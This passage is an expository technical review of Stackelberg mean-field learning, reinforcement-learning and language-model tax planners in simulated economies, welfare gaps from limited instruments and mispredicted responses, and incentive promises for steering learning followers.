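The households' extra updates between tax changes take time. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Evans and colleagues, 2025) removes this inner loop of updates. In each round, its algorithm slightly adjusts the leader's policy, the representative follower's policy, the estimated distribution of the crowd and the estimates of long-run value. The leader takes the smallest steps, so the followers can roughly keep up.

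Zeng and colleagues prove that the leader approaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero. After k rounds, the smallest squared hypergradient so far is at most about 1/√k, apart from constants and logarithms. Halving the bound on the hypergradient itself therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. An earlier single-loop method, designed for simpler nested problems, takes about 32 times as many. They describe their result as the first guarantee for Stackelberg mean-field games that holds after a finite number of rounds.

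The leader's update uses only the direct effect of its policy, with the crowd's distribution held fixed. The proof therefore needs a condition called gradient alignment. Let F be the hypergradient, which includes the followers' response, and let D be the direct gradient. For some positive constants η₁ and η₂, every leader policy must satisfy

η₁ × (F · D) ≥ |F|² and η₂ × (F · D) ≥ |D|².

The direct effect must point in roughly the same direction as the full effect. Suppose raising a fixed charge on rich households directly reduces inequality by 1 unit, and the households' response undoes 0.3 units of that. Then the direct effect D is 1 and the full effect F is 0.7, so the leader changes the charge in the right direction but overestimates the benefit.

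The two-road example fails the condition because a toll has no direct effect on travel time. When there is no toll, D is 0 and F is −1, so the first inequality would require 0 to be at least 1. A leader using this algorithm would never introduce a toll, no matter how slowly it updated or how well the drivers kept up.

The two inequalities also imply that F is zero exactly where D is zero. Zeng and colleagues note that if the crowd's distribution is fixed, any policy with a direct gradient of zero is the leader's best one. The stationary points the algorithm looks for are therefore Nash equilibria. In effect, the guarantee covers only games in which a leader at a Nash equilibrium can gain almost nothing from a small change of policy, even after the followers respond. This is less restrictive than an earlier assumption, which required the leader's reward to be independent of the crowd and the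 followers' rewards to be independent of the leader.

The proof also relies on an entropy bonus for followers that is large enough to make their equilibrium unique. The algorithm therefore solves a modified game, in which followers behave more randomly than in the original game.

Zeng and colleagues ran 30 trials of their method in each of three simulated markets. None of the leaders aimed to raise social welfare. In one market, the leader opened a shop to compete with an existing attraction. It chose the same spot as the attraction when customers didn't mind crowds, and spread its choices evenly over all locations when they cared only about avoiding crowds. In another, the leader used penalties and bonuses to steer firms toward a target level of inventory. Leaders usually learned faster with this method than with earlier mean-field methods. In the inventory market, however, the leader earned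 somewhat more when it and the followers were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues think this may be because their method assumed a bell-shaped distribution of inventories.

### Differentiating through the crowd's adaptation

Corecco and colleagues do include the followers' response in the leader's gradient. The leader sets numbers in a game's rules, such as the prices of different places. A simulated crowd of followers then adapts to these rules over several hundred small steps, and the algorithm works backwards through all of those steps to calculate how changing the rules would have altered the outcome.

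Looking many steps ahead avoids the weakness of Yang and colleagues' meta-gradient leader, which looked only one step ahead. If drivers close a tenth of the remaining gap to their equilibrium at each step, a leader that looks 50 steps ahead accounts for 99.5 per cent of their eventual response.

Working backwards normally requires the computer to store every step. The algorithm can instead store every 20th of 400 steps and recalculate the others as needed. In an auction with 25 rounds, it used 0.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17 for the standard approach. However, the method requires the designer to have a model of the followers' rewards and of how their states change.

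Corecco and colleagues also bound the error from treating a finite number of followers as infinite. If N followers all use the mean-field equilibrium policy, none can gain more than a constant times 1/√N by deviating, and the leader's payoff falls short of the prediction by no more than a similar amount. So having a hundred times as many followers cuts the bound to a tenth. The main assumption is that rewards and movements between states change smoothly with the distribution. Auctions violate this assumption, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner, but a separate proof gives the same rate for them. In the worst case, the constant for auctions grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

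In the two-road example, the error comes from the randomness of individual drivers' choices. If 100 drivers each toss a coin, the share on B typically misses one half by about 0.05. With 10,000 drivers, it misses by about 0.005. The effect on welfare is much smaller, because the average journey time changes little near the best split. With 100 drivers, the average journey time is 0.7525 hours instead of 0.75.

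In tests, about 100 bidders were enough to bring the auctions' actual revenue very close to the mean-field prediction. The learned rules set how many items to sell in each round and what the winners paid. They raised more revenue than ordinary first-price auctions, in which winners pay their bids, and more than rules found by methods that only compared results. In the hardest setting, the mix of bidders changed between auctions, and the leader had to infer from their bids how much they valued the items.

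But as with tolls, higher revenue can mean lower welfare. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are enough items for 80 per cent of bidders. A price of 0.2 sells every item, which raises revenue of 0.16 and creates a total value of 0.48 per bidder. A price of 0.5 sells to only half the bidders. Revenue rises by 56 per cent to 0.25 per bidder, but total value falls by 22 per cent to 0.375 because some items go unused.

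In a test with beach visitors, the leader's goal is closer to a public one. The visitors want to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the leader charges for places on the beach to reduce congestion. The visitors start out evenly spread, which is the least congested arrangement. The leader's objective would therefore be highest if nobody moved, even if many visitors wanted to be closer to the bar.

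### When followers are not interchangeable

Laurière identifies two assumptions behind the standard mean-field model. Homogeneity means all players have the same kind of dynamics and costs, although they may be in different states. Anonymity means each player is affected only by the overall distribution, not by who the others are.

The approximation fails when a follower is large enough for its own choices to change the distribution. If one haulage company ran every vehicle on the two roads, it would split them evenly without a toll, because all the delays on B would fall on its own vehicles. A toll of 0.5 would charge it for those delays again, and it would put only a quarter of its vehicles on B, raising the average journey to 0.81 hours. The toll still produces an even split if the company runs up to half the vehicles, because individual drivers fill the space it leaves on B. Laurière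 describes models that add a major player to the crowd.

Networks pose a different problem, because a population average can hide differences between people's contacts. If 10 per cent of a country is infected but all the cases are in one town, a resident elsewhere faces much less risk than if the cases were spread evenly. A model can account for this by including each person's town in their state. A network in which everyone has different contacts is harder to represent. One approach uses a graphon, a function that gives the strength of the connection between any two positions in an infinitely large network.

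A leader who plans for an average follower can also mispredict behavior when followers' preferences differ. Suppose half the drivers give the toll a weight of 0.5 and half give it a weight of 1.5. With a toll of 1 on road B, the drivers who mind the toll less all stay on B and the others take A, which is the best possible split. A model with one average driver, whose weight is 1, wrongly predicts that this toll will empty B. To predict the split correctly, the model has to track how drivers are distributed across types as well as roads.

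The methods differ in how well they can account for differences among followers. In the tax experiment, households with different circumstances share one policy network. The electricity study by He and colleagues uses a separate aggregator for each of its three locations. In the auctions, each bidder's value is part of its state. *Mean Field Stackelberg Game for Production and Carbon Emission Reduction* (2026) gives each region a type made up of two numbers and assumes that the distribution of types converges as the number of regions grows.

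Zeng and colleagues treat all followers as identical. Adding a type to each follower's state wouldn't be enough to extend their guarantee to permanent differences, such as a disability that limits how much someone can work, because their proof requires that followers can move from any state to any other.

More types also mean fewer followers of each type. If 1,000 drivers are split evenly among 50 types, each type has only 20 drivers. When each driver tosses a coin to choose a road, the share of one type that takes B typically differs from one half by about 0.11, compared with 0.016 for all 1,000 drivers. The leader may still predict total traffic well, but it will be much less certain how a toll affects any one type.

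## Have learned tax policies raised welfare in simulated economies?

Most studies of learned income taxes compare them with Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula, which gives the best marginal tax rate (the rate on the next coin earned) at each level of income. The formula depends on elasticity, which measures how strongly people's incomes react to tax. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising the marginal rate from 50 to 55 per cent lowers incomes by about 5 per cent, because people keep 45 per cent of each extra coin instead of 50, which is 10 per cent less.

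To see where the formula comes from, suppose a government slightly raises the rate on a narrow band of income, such as the part between 100 and 110 coins a year. Everyone who earns more than that pays a little more tax, and the government shares the money equally among the whole population. But people whose income falls within the band now keep less of any extra earnings. They work less, and the government loses some of the tax they used to pay. People above the band face the same tax on their next coin as before, so the formula assumes that they don't change how much they work. At the best rate, the gain from redistribution equals the lost revenue, which gives

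rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here e is the elasticity, and G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above the band, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The number a is the income at the band times the density of people there, divided by the share of people above the band. It is large when a higher rate would discourage many people and collect more from only a few. If G is 0.25 and a is 1.5, the tax rate is 50 per cent when the elasticity is 0.5 and 33 per cent when it is 1.

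### A test with a known answer

The formula assumes that each person makes a single choice about how much to work, and that this choice doesn't affect anyone else's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their tax planner, the AI Economist, in a simulated economy that meets these assumptions. Each of 100 workers has an hourly wage between 1.24 and 159.1 and chooses how many hours to work. A worker's utility is after-tax income plus a refund that is the same for every worker, minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5 for the effort.

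The elasticity in this economy follows from the disutility of work, which is 0.00175 × hours^2.5 for an extra hour. A worker adds hours until this equals the after-tax hourly wage. At a given wage, hours are therefore proportional to the share of the wage that the worker keeps, raised to the power 1/2.5, so the elasticity is 0.4 for everyone.

The learned tax schedule closely matched Saez's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Welfare was much lower with no tax or with a simplified version of the US federal schedule. The planner therefore found a known optimum by trial and error, without using Saez's formula.

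### An economy with trade

The main experiments use a world called Gather-Trade-Build, where no formula gives the best tax policy. Four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as moving or gathering.

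An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5 percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner divides the revenue equally among all workers.

The workers learned to specialise without being programmed to. Those with little building skill gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Higher taxes made incomes more equal but reduced production, which was always highest with no taxes.

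### Keeping the training stable

The planner and the workers learn at the same time, so each faces a problem that keeps changing. A worker who has barely learned to build could lose most of its income to a random tax and learn that work never pays. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by introducing the difficulties gradually:

1. The workers first learn without taxes, for 25 or 50 million steps (the paper gives both figures). Effort costs little at first and then more, because most actions take effort and few bring in money.
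2. The planner then starts to set taxes almost at random. No rate can exceed 10 per cent initially, and the cap rises over 27 million steps.
3. Over the first 50 million steps with taxes, a strong entropy bonus keeps the planner's choices varied and then gradually weakens. The planner and the workers continue to learn together until they have had a billion steps with taxes.

The random taxes give the workers practice in responding to many different schedules before the planner begins to optimise. The workers also update their policy ten times as often as the planner.

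### How large were the gains?

With four workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by over 8 per cent on the sum of utilities weighted toward the poor, and by over 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. Zheng and colleagues also tried four maps where water cut some workers off from the wood. The learned taxes produced the highest average welfare on all four, although on one map their lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

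The larger gains on equality times productivity are less surprising given that the Saez formula maximises a different goal, a weighted sum of utilities. The formula can serve equality times productivity only through the choice of elasticity, which Zheng and colleagues tuned separately for each goal. The learned policies improved on the formula, but nobody knows the best attainable welfare in this simulated economy, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

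The learned schedule looks unlike most real ones. With four workers, marginal rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for such schedules to be explained intuitively, which would be a drawback if a government had to defend one to taxpayers.

### Moving income between years

High-income workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. This works when the marginal rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent on anything more. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 + 50 = 100 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50 + 10 = 60.

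If the two rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 20 over the two years and the other still pays 60, so shifting income no longer helps. Zheng and colleagues likewise did not see workers use this strategy under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The learned taxes raised welfare despite the avoidance because the planner trained with workers who were already avoiding taxes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that households in TaxAI, the larger simulation in the previous section, also learned to avoid taxes.

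### Why the measured elasticity gave the wrong tax

To use Saez's formula in a real economy, a government has to estimate the elasticity from data. Zheng and colleagues estimated it in the four-worker world by training workers under various flat taxes and measuring how total income changed with the share that workers kept. This gave an elasticity of about 0.87. But when they tried many values in the formula, welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3. In the earlier example with G = 0.25 and a = 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 36 per cent to 14 per cent.

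They attribute much of the mismatch to trade. When the planner raised the tax on income between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay it. But that builder then bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less. The formula leaves out this effect, so it sets the top rates too high unless the elasticity is overstated to compensate.

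The regression was on total income, so it couldn't have detected the whole effect. Coins enter this economy only when someone builds a house, so a lower price for wood moves income from gatherers to builders without changing the total. That shift matters a great deal when the welfare function gives extra weight to the poor.

### Is the result an equilibrium?

Joint training partly avoids the mistake of treating the workers' behaviour as fixed. The workers see the current tax rates and their network has learned to respond to many different ones, so a higher tax changes what they do even if the network stays the same during a planner update. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) interprets the early training stages as preparing workers who can respond to whatever the planner chooses.

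This only works to the extent that the workers' responses are accurate. As the planner's choices narrow, the workers get less practice with other schedules. The planner might then reject a good schedule because the workers handle it badly at first. Later methods tested on similar tax problems face the same difficulty. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), for example, the workers also keep learning throughout.

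One check is exploitability, the amount that players could gain by changing only their own policies. Even zero exploitability would establish only a Nash equilibrium. According to Rawat, Curry and colleagues applied this check to an economy with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. They found several very different approximate equilibria in one version of the economy, so the outcome of training may depend on where it starts. Without staged training, the players learned nothing useful.

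The workers also share a single network, as Zheng and colleagues explained in the first version of their paper, and differ only in what they observe. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this means no worker can learn something before its competitors do. In a real economy, the first people to find a tax loophole can profit from it for years before others copy them.

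Rawat calls the gains over Saez "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the welfare function and the workers can respond only in ways the simulation allows. They can't emigrate or hide income, for example.

### Does the planner need so much training?

Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced everything the tax planner observed with a constant, and its performance didn't change. The planner's network has a memory, so it could still have varied the rates from year to year, but it could no longer react to the economy. Seven fixed rates might therefore have done just as well. If so, part of the planner's gain over the tuned Saez formula may come from having seven numbers to adjust rather than one.

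Training a neural network takes a lot of computation when the policy is only seven numbers. Gasztowtt and colleagues instead used a language model to choose the policy. They prompt it with a description of the problem and a list of the policies tried so far with their payoffs, and it proposes the next one. The followers adapt to each new policy before it is scored, and the language model needs no further training.

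They tested this approach in three games:

- In Harvest, seven players pick apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. The leader taxes players according to how many apples they have just picked.
- In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone leaves them to clean a river. The leader pays or charges players for harvesting, cleaning and everything else.
- Escape Room is a harder version of the door-and-lever game on which Yang and colleagues tested their meta-gradient leader. It has five players and three levers, only one of which works at a time.

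The table shows each planner's final payoff and the number of game steps it took to settle. The reinforcement learning planner uses Zheng and colleagues' method. The ε-greedy method usually repeats the best policy so far and sometimes tries a random one, while UCB favours policies it has rarely tried.

| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 after 36,000 | 35.6 after 90,000 | 25.3 after 32 |
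| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 after 51,000 | 39.2 after 89,000 | 24.4 after 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.7 after 984,000 | 43.9 after 2,465,000 | 23.5 after 5,050 |
| ε-greedy | 44.0 after 587,000 | 38.2 after 2,003,000 | 24.0 after 4,840 |
| UCB | 47.5 after 1,574,000 | 25.9, never settled | 26.4 after 4,301 |

The language models needed to try far fewer policies than the reinforcement learning planner. In Harvest, they played three games of 1,000 steps to score each policy, and GPT-4o mini settled after about 12 policies. The reinforcement learning planner played one game per policy and needed almost 1,000 policies. These counts exclude the steps that followers spent adapting to each policy, but the overall pattern was the same when Gasztowtt and colleagues included them.

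In Clean Up, the language models were faster, but the reinforcement learning planner ended up with a clearly higher payoff. It rewarded cleaning with about 2.75, while Gemini settled at about 2.0. The language models tended to make small changes to earlier policies and avoid extreme ones, so they sometimes stopped improving.

Much of their advantage came from the description of the problem. Both models did worse in all three games when prompted only for numbers that would maximise an unknown function. Overharvesting is a textbook problem with a well-known remedy, so the models might need more attempts in an economy unlike anything in their training data.

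Yang and colleagues' meta-gradient leader did badly in all three games, although a similar leader had succeeded in their own Escape Room game. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because its followers had only one game to adapt to each policy.

### Taxpayers played by a language model

The followers can be language models too. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to simulate 100 workers and a tax planner. The workers' skills are drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and each worker has a short biography, such as a nurse's or a small-company founder's. The workers choose their weekly hours. Once per tax year, the planner can change the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points, and its prompt includes the best tax schedules found so far.

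The workers adapt over many steps, but one of their prompts states that working less has lowered their utility and that they should therefore work more. Much of their learning may come from these instructions rather than from any human-like judgement about taxes.

Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year, which is the time workers get to adapt before the planner changes the rates again. The table shows welfare as a share of a reference optimum, and the last column is calculated from the total length of each run.

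| Steps per tax year | Share of optimum | Tax years in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% | 39 |
| 16 | 64.9% | 38 |
| 64 | 84.9% | 31 |
| 128 | 90.0% | 47 |
| 256 | 90.0% | 23 |

The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax, so tax years longer than 128 steps brought no further gain. The planner with the shortest tax years did poorly even though it had more attempts than the one with the longest, probably because it judged taxes before the workers had adjusted.

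The score also depended on the planner's prompt, which included instructions to try new schedules at first and to stick to the best ones later. Leaving out the first instruction lowered the score from 84.9 to 77.9 per cent, and leaving out the second lowered it to 63.0 per cent.

### Did the language model beat Saez?

In Karten and colleagues' main results, the planner's learned tax schedule produced lower social welfare than the schedule labelled "Saez", although they claim in their abstract that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions. With the seven US tax brackets, the learned schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US schedule and the "Saez" schedule raised it by 114 per cent, so the learned schedule achieved 90 per cent (1.93/2.14) of the "Saez" schedule's welfare. The "Saez" schedule also produced more welfare in a simpler test with three brackets.

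However, Karten and colleagues didn't use the formula for the seven-bracket "Saez" schedule, because they couldn't estimate a single elasticity for these workers. Instead, they tried small changes to the tax rates and kept the best result. With three brackets, they used the formula but started from the language model's solution. They argue that the formula would not have found the equilibrium without this starting point. The results therefore show that further search can improve on the language model's schedule, but not how the formula would do by itself or whether an even better schedule exists far from the starting point.

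The gain of 93 per cent over the US schedule also depends on an unusual measure of utility. In the seven-bracket test, the language model classifies each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with the tax. A dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility, set so that a mismatch of one bracket halves the worker's utility. A new tax that met a worker's stated preferences could therefore double that worker's measured utility, even if income and hours stayed the same. In the example Karten and colleagues plot, the final tax removed almost all of this penalty, so much of the reported gain may come from satisfaction.

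GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o scored higher than Llama, reaching 97.8 and 98.2 per cent of the optimum. Karten and colleagues describe the comparison as swapping the model used in the simulation, so the improvement may come from the workers as well as the planner. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could achieve.

### Electing the planner

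In another version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it. Each candidate proposes a tax schedule and writes a platform to persuade voters. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other. They held their own utility at about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Such a planner maximises the welfare of a majority, which can differ greatly from the welfare of society as a whole.

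With 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner had an unusually good tax schedule and drifted when the winner had a poor one. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when workers have different preferences. Frequent elections lead to more experiments with taxes, but each winner's commitment lasts only a year, and the next winner can drop a good schedule. A peak in welfare is therefore weaker evidence for their conclusion than a high average would be.

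### When simulated households disagree

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also used language models for both roles, with 50 households over 120 simulated months. After about month 40, the learned taxes scored higher on equality times productivity than the US schedule, a Saez schedule and no tax. This held for three language models as the planner, although the result with GPT-4o fell slightly after month 100.

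The planner's prompt contained an instruction to "build a society that you consider best for society" and recent figures for equality and productivity, but no instruction to maximise the measure that Wang and colleagues used. The language model therefore chose the goal as well as the taxes, and its choice happened to score well on that measure.

The Saez benchmark may be unreliable because the general formula printed in the paper's appendix makes tax rates rise with elasticity at any realistic income, when they should fall. If the simulation used the printed formula, beating the benchmark is only weak evidence for the learned policy.

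Taxes also affected production differently in the two economies. In Gather-Trade-Build, production was highest without taxes. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the economy without taxes had the lowest productivity and more than 10 per cent unemployment. They measure productivity by households' wealth instead of their income, which may explain part of the difference. Prices in their economy also rise and fall with demand, so redistribution might encourage spending and work. Whatever the cause, planners trained in these two economies would learn very different lessons about taxes.

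*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, warns that behaviour simulated with a language model may reflect the model's biases instead of the population being simulated. It recommends using such simulations alongside existing methods, for example to generate hypotheses and test how robust they are.

### Trying taxes in a model economy first

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (November 2026) let a language model test taxes in a simulated US economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when the language model chose taxes without testing them, and 10.29 per cent higher when an epidemic hit the economy. Higher GDP doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare, because GDP doesn't count the effort of work.

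This economy is closer to real data than the others. Mi and colleagues trained its households to imitate American survey data from 2014 to 2018, and the model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures. In the survey years after 2019, the predicted distribution of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9 per cent, and that of hours worked by 78.0 per cent.

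But the planner tested its taxes in the same model used to score them, so the gains in GDP would shrink if real households reacted differently. Imitation is also open to the Lucas critique, because the simulated households respond to new taxes according to patterns learned under old ones, whereas the workers in Gather-Trade-Build work out a new best response.

The model is worst at predicting how individual households change their behaviour. Mi and colleagues divide the typical error by the spread of the real changes, so lower scores are better, and predicting the same average change for every household would score about 1. The model scored 0.88 for changes in consumption and 0.94 for changes in hours. It therefore explains only about a tenth of the variation in how hours change. A planner needs to predict that response accurately to set an income tax well.

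## Why can the outcome fall short of what the incentives were designed to achieve?

A planner that mispredicts how people respond to a tax will probably set the wrong tax, but the outcome can fall short for other reasons too. The two-road example, where the best split gives an average journey of 0.75 hours, can show several causes at once. Suppose the law caps the toll on B at 0.2. The city trains a program on simulated drivers, and the program settles on a toll of 0.15. The real drivers then mind the toll only half as much as the simulated ones did.

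| Situation | Average journey (hours) | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 0.75 | |
| Best toll under the cap, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Learned toll, 0.15 | 0.8725 | 0.0325 |
| Same toll, real drivers | 0.931 | 0.058 |

The welfare gap is about 0.181 hours per driver. Half of it comes from limited instruments, since no toll the city may charge produces the best split of drivers. Imperfect learning adds 0.0325 hours because the program stopped short of the best permitted toll. The remaining 0.058 hours arises because the city misjudged how drivers would respond. It expected 15 per cent of them to leave road B, and only 7.5 per cent did. The same kind of loss can occur when a planner's model leaves out workers' ability to shift income between years, or when followers mislead a leader that learns from them.

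The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If the calculation uses the real drivers from the start, the best toll under the cap is still 0.2, and the average journey takes 0.91 hours. The cap then accounts for 0.16 hours of the gap, the learning for 0.021, and the wrong response rule for none. The wrong rule made the city's forecast inaccurate but did not change the toll it aimed for. Without the cap, the rule would have led the city to charge 0.5 when the right toll was 1, and the average journey would have taken 0.8125 hours.

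Errors can also cancel. If the program learns a toll of 0.4 instead of 0.5, but drivers mind tolls 25 per cent more than the city assumed, they split evenly and the gap is zero. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the learning and the response rule were both good.

### When followers could settle in more than one way

On the two roads, each toll leads to only one split. Now suppose two firms must each decide whether to adopt a shared technology. Each gets 3 if both adopt and 0 if it adopts alone. A firm that doesn't adopt gets 1. Both adopting is a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither adopting, because a firm that switched alone would get less. Total welfare is 6 if both adopt and 2 if neither does.

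The welfare gap has a fourth part, which arises because the leader's response rule doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach. A leader may correctly assume that they will reach an equilibrium, but expect welfare of 6 and get 2.

The optimistic and pessimistic conventions for ties extend to this case. An optimistic leader judges each rule by the equilibrium that is best for the leader, and a pessimistic leader judges it by the worst one. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the two solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria. Optimism is easier to defend with one follower, who loses nothing in a tie by doing what the leader wants. A small change to the rule usually breaks the tie, as a slightly lower tax did for the worker in the first section. But *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives examples with risk-sensitive followers in which no small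 change to the leader's policy makes the favourable response the only best one.

The argument from indifference fails when there are several followers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, point out that the leader's favourite equilibrium may be a bad one for the followers, who then have no reason to choose it. Even when all the followers prefer that equilibrium, as the two firms do, they may not reach it. Each firm should adopt only if it thinks the other will adopt with a probability above 1/3, so if both think the probability is lower, neither adopts.

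Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, treat the optimistic and pessimistic values as bounds on the leader's payoff, whichever equilibrium the followers reach. The pessimistic value, the lower bound, is much harder to calculate, even if followers never randomise. To find the optimistic value, the leader can take each combination of follower actions, find the best policy that makes it an equilibrium, and keep the best result. With two followers who have ten actions each, that means solving 100 linear programmes, which a computer does quickly.

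A pessimistic leader must also rule out every equilibrium that would give it less. To rule one out, it must make some follower want to deviate, and it can choose which follower and which deviation. Each additional equilibrium to rule out multiplies the number of possible choices. Coniglio and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

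There may also be no best pessimistic policy. Suppose the leader can only pay the same subsidy to every adopter and counts the money as a cost. With a subsidy of exactly 1, a firm that adopts alone gets 1, no more than it gets by not adopting, so neither firm adopting is still an equilibrium. Any higher subsidy rules out that equilibrium but leaves the leader with less than 6 − 2 = 4. The leader can get as close to 4 as it likes by bringing the subsidy closer to 1, but it can't reach 4.

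### Promises that cost nothing

The leader can do better by promising money only to a firm that adopts alone. If it promises 1.01, adopting alone is worth 1.01, adopting together is still worth 3, and not adopting is worth 1. Each firm is now better off adopting whether or not the other does, so both adopt and the leader pays nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, develop this idea for an outsider who can't change a game's rules or fine anyone, but can commit to payments. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. An outcome has a k-implementation if promised payments can make players choose it while the leader actually pays at most k. The lowest possible price of an outcome is

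the sum over all players of the most each could gain by deviating from it alone.

Nobody gains by deviating from a Nash equilibrium, so the price is zero for an equilibrium and positive for any other outcome. If the leader wanted only the first firm to adopt, the price would be 3, because the first firm could gain 1 by not adopting and the second could gain 2 by adopting.

A leader can also use promises to determine who does what. In an example by Monderer and Tennenholtz, two users choose between a fast server worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a server halves its value for both. The leader promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user is now better off choosing the fast server and the second the slow one. They therefore use different servers, and the leader pays nothing.

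The method works only if the leader can observe what everyone did and everyone trusts it to pay. The leader doesn't need to know the payoffs exactly, because it can promise more than necessary at no cost if the payment never falls due. If it knows only that not adopting is worth between 1 and 2, it can promise 2.01. But a promise above 5 is risky, because the firms can together earn more than 6 by agreeing that only one will adopt and sharing the money. Mistakes also cost the leader money. If each firm independently fails to adopt 5 per cent of the time, exactly one adopts in 9.5 per cent of cases, and a promise of 1.01 costs an average of about 0.10.

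Calculating the price of inducing a single outcome is easy, but finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard if the leader would accept any outcome from a set.

If a promise is only just large enough, a slight reduction can make the outcome much worse. Lowering it from 1.01 to 0.99 reduces the value of the worst equilibrium from 6 to 2. Li, Zhang and Zhu warn that small errors in the leader's policy can change the set of equilibria like this, which may invalidate numerical methods that find only approximately optimal policies. They therefore allow followers to settle on any approximate equilibrium and plan for the worst one. If the firms ignore gains smaller than 0.05, a promise of 1.01 may not move them, but a promise of 1.10 will.

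*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) applies the same caution to a single follower who may choose any action within δ of its best payoff. It measures the leader's ability to steer the follower by the inducibility gap, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better for the follower than all the others. In the savings-tax game from the first section, the low tax makes saving better than spending by 1, and the high tax makes spending better by 1, so the inducibility gap is 1. If the citizen ignores gains below 0.2, the government can make saving better by 0.2 by choosing the low tax with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, which lowers its own payoff from 3.5 to 3.4.

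### Steering followers who are still learning

Followers who learn by trial and error don't avoid dominated actions from the start, so the leader has to make some of the payments it promised. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask how much a leader must spend if it knows only that the followers are no-regret learners.

A proof shows that no fixed total budget is always enough to steer learners to the target equilibrium. When neither firm adopts, neither regrets its choice, so no-regret learners may keep not adopting until the leader pays them to change, and they may go back when the money runs out. However, the average payment per round can shrink to zero. In each round, the leader pays a small bonus to every follower that plays its part in the target equilibrium, and compensates that follower if others don't play theirs.

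For example, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bonus is 0.1, and each of two followers has a total regret of at most 1,000 after a million rounds. A follower loses at least 0.1 whenever it deviates from its intended action, so it can deviate in at most 10,000 rounds, or 1 per cent. The average payment per follower per round is at most about 0.11, which covers the bonus and compensation of up to 1 when the other follower deviates. A bonus of 0.03 lowers this limit to about 0.06 but allows each follower to deviate in up to about 3 per cent of rounds.

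With the best choice of bonus, the average payment and the share of rounds away from the target both shrink at a rate of T^(−1/4) over T rounds. Halving them takes 16 times as many rounds, and the total payment grows eightfold.

Games with several stages are harder if the leader sees only what happened, because it can't reward followers for what they would have done in situations that never arose. No fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for all such games. If the limit can grow over time, the guaranteed bound shrinks as T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. In most of the games tested, though, a limit of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm to the exact equilibrium.

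The fixed-budget result also covers followers who abandon a good equilibrium for no reason. Most learning algorithms wouldn't do that, since a firm used to joint adoption loses by leaving it. A leader who knows more about how followers learn can therefore hope to pay incentives for a while and then stop.

### What a wrong model of learning costs

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies followers whose next policy depends only on their current policy and the rewards on offer. The leader knows the payoffs but not how the followers learn, and it has only one chance to steer them. It can first practise on simulations of every learning rule it considers possible.

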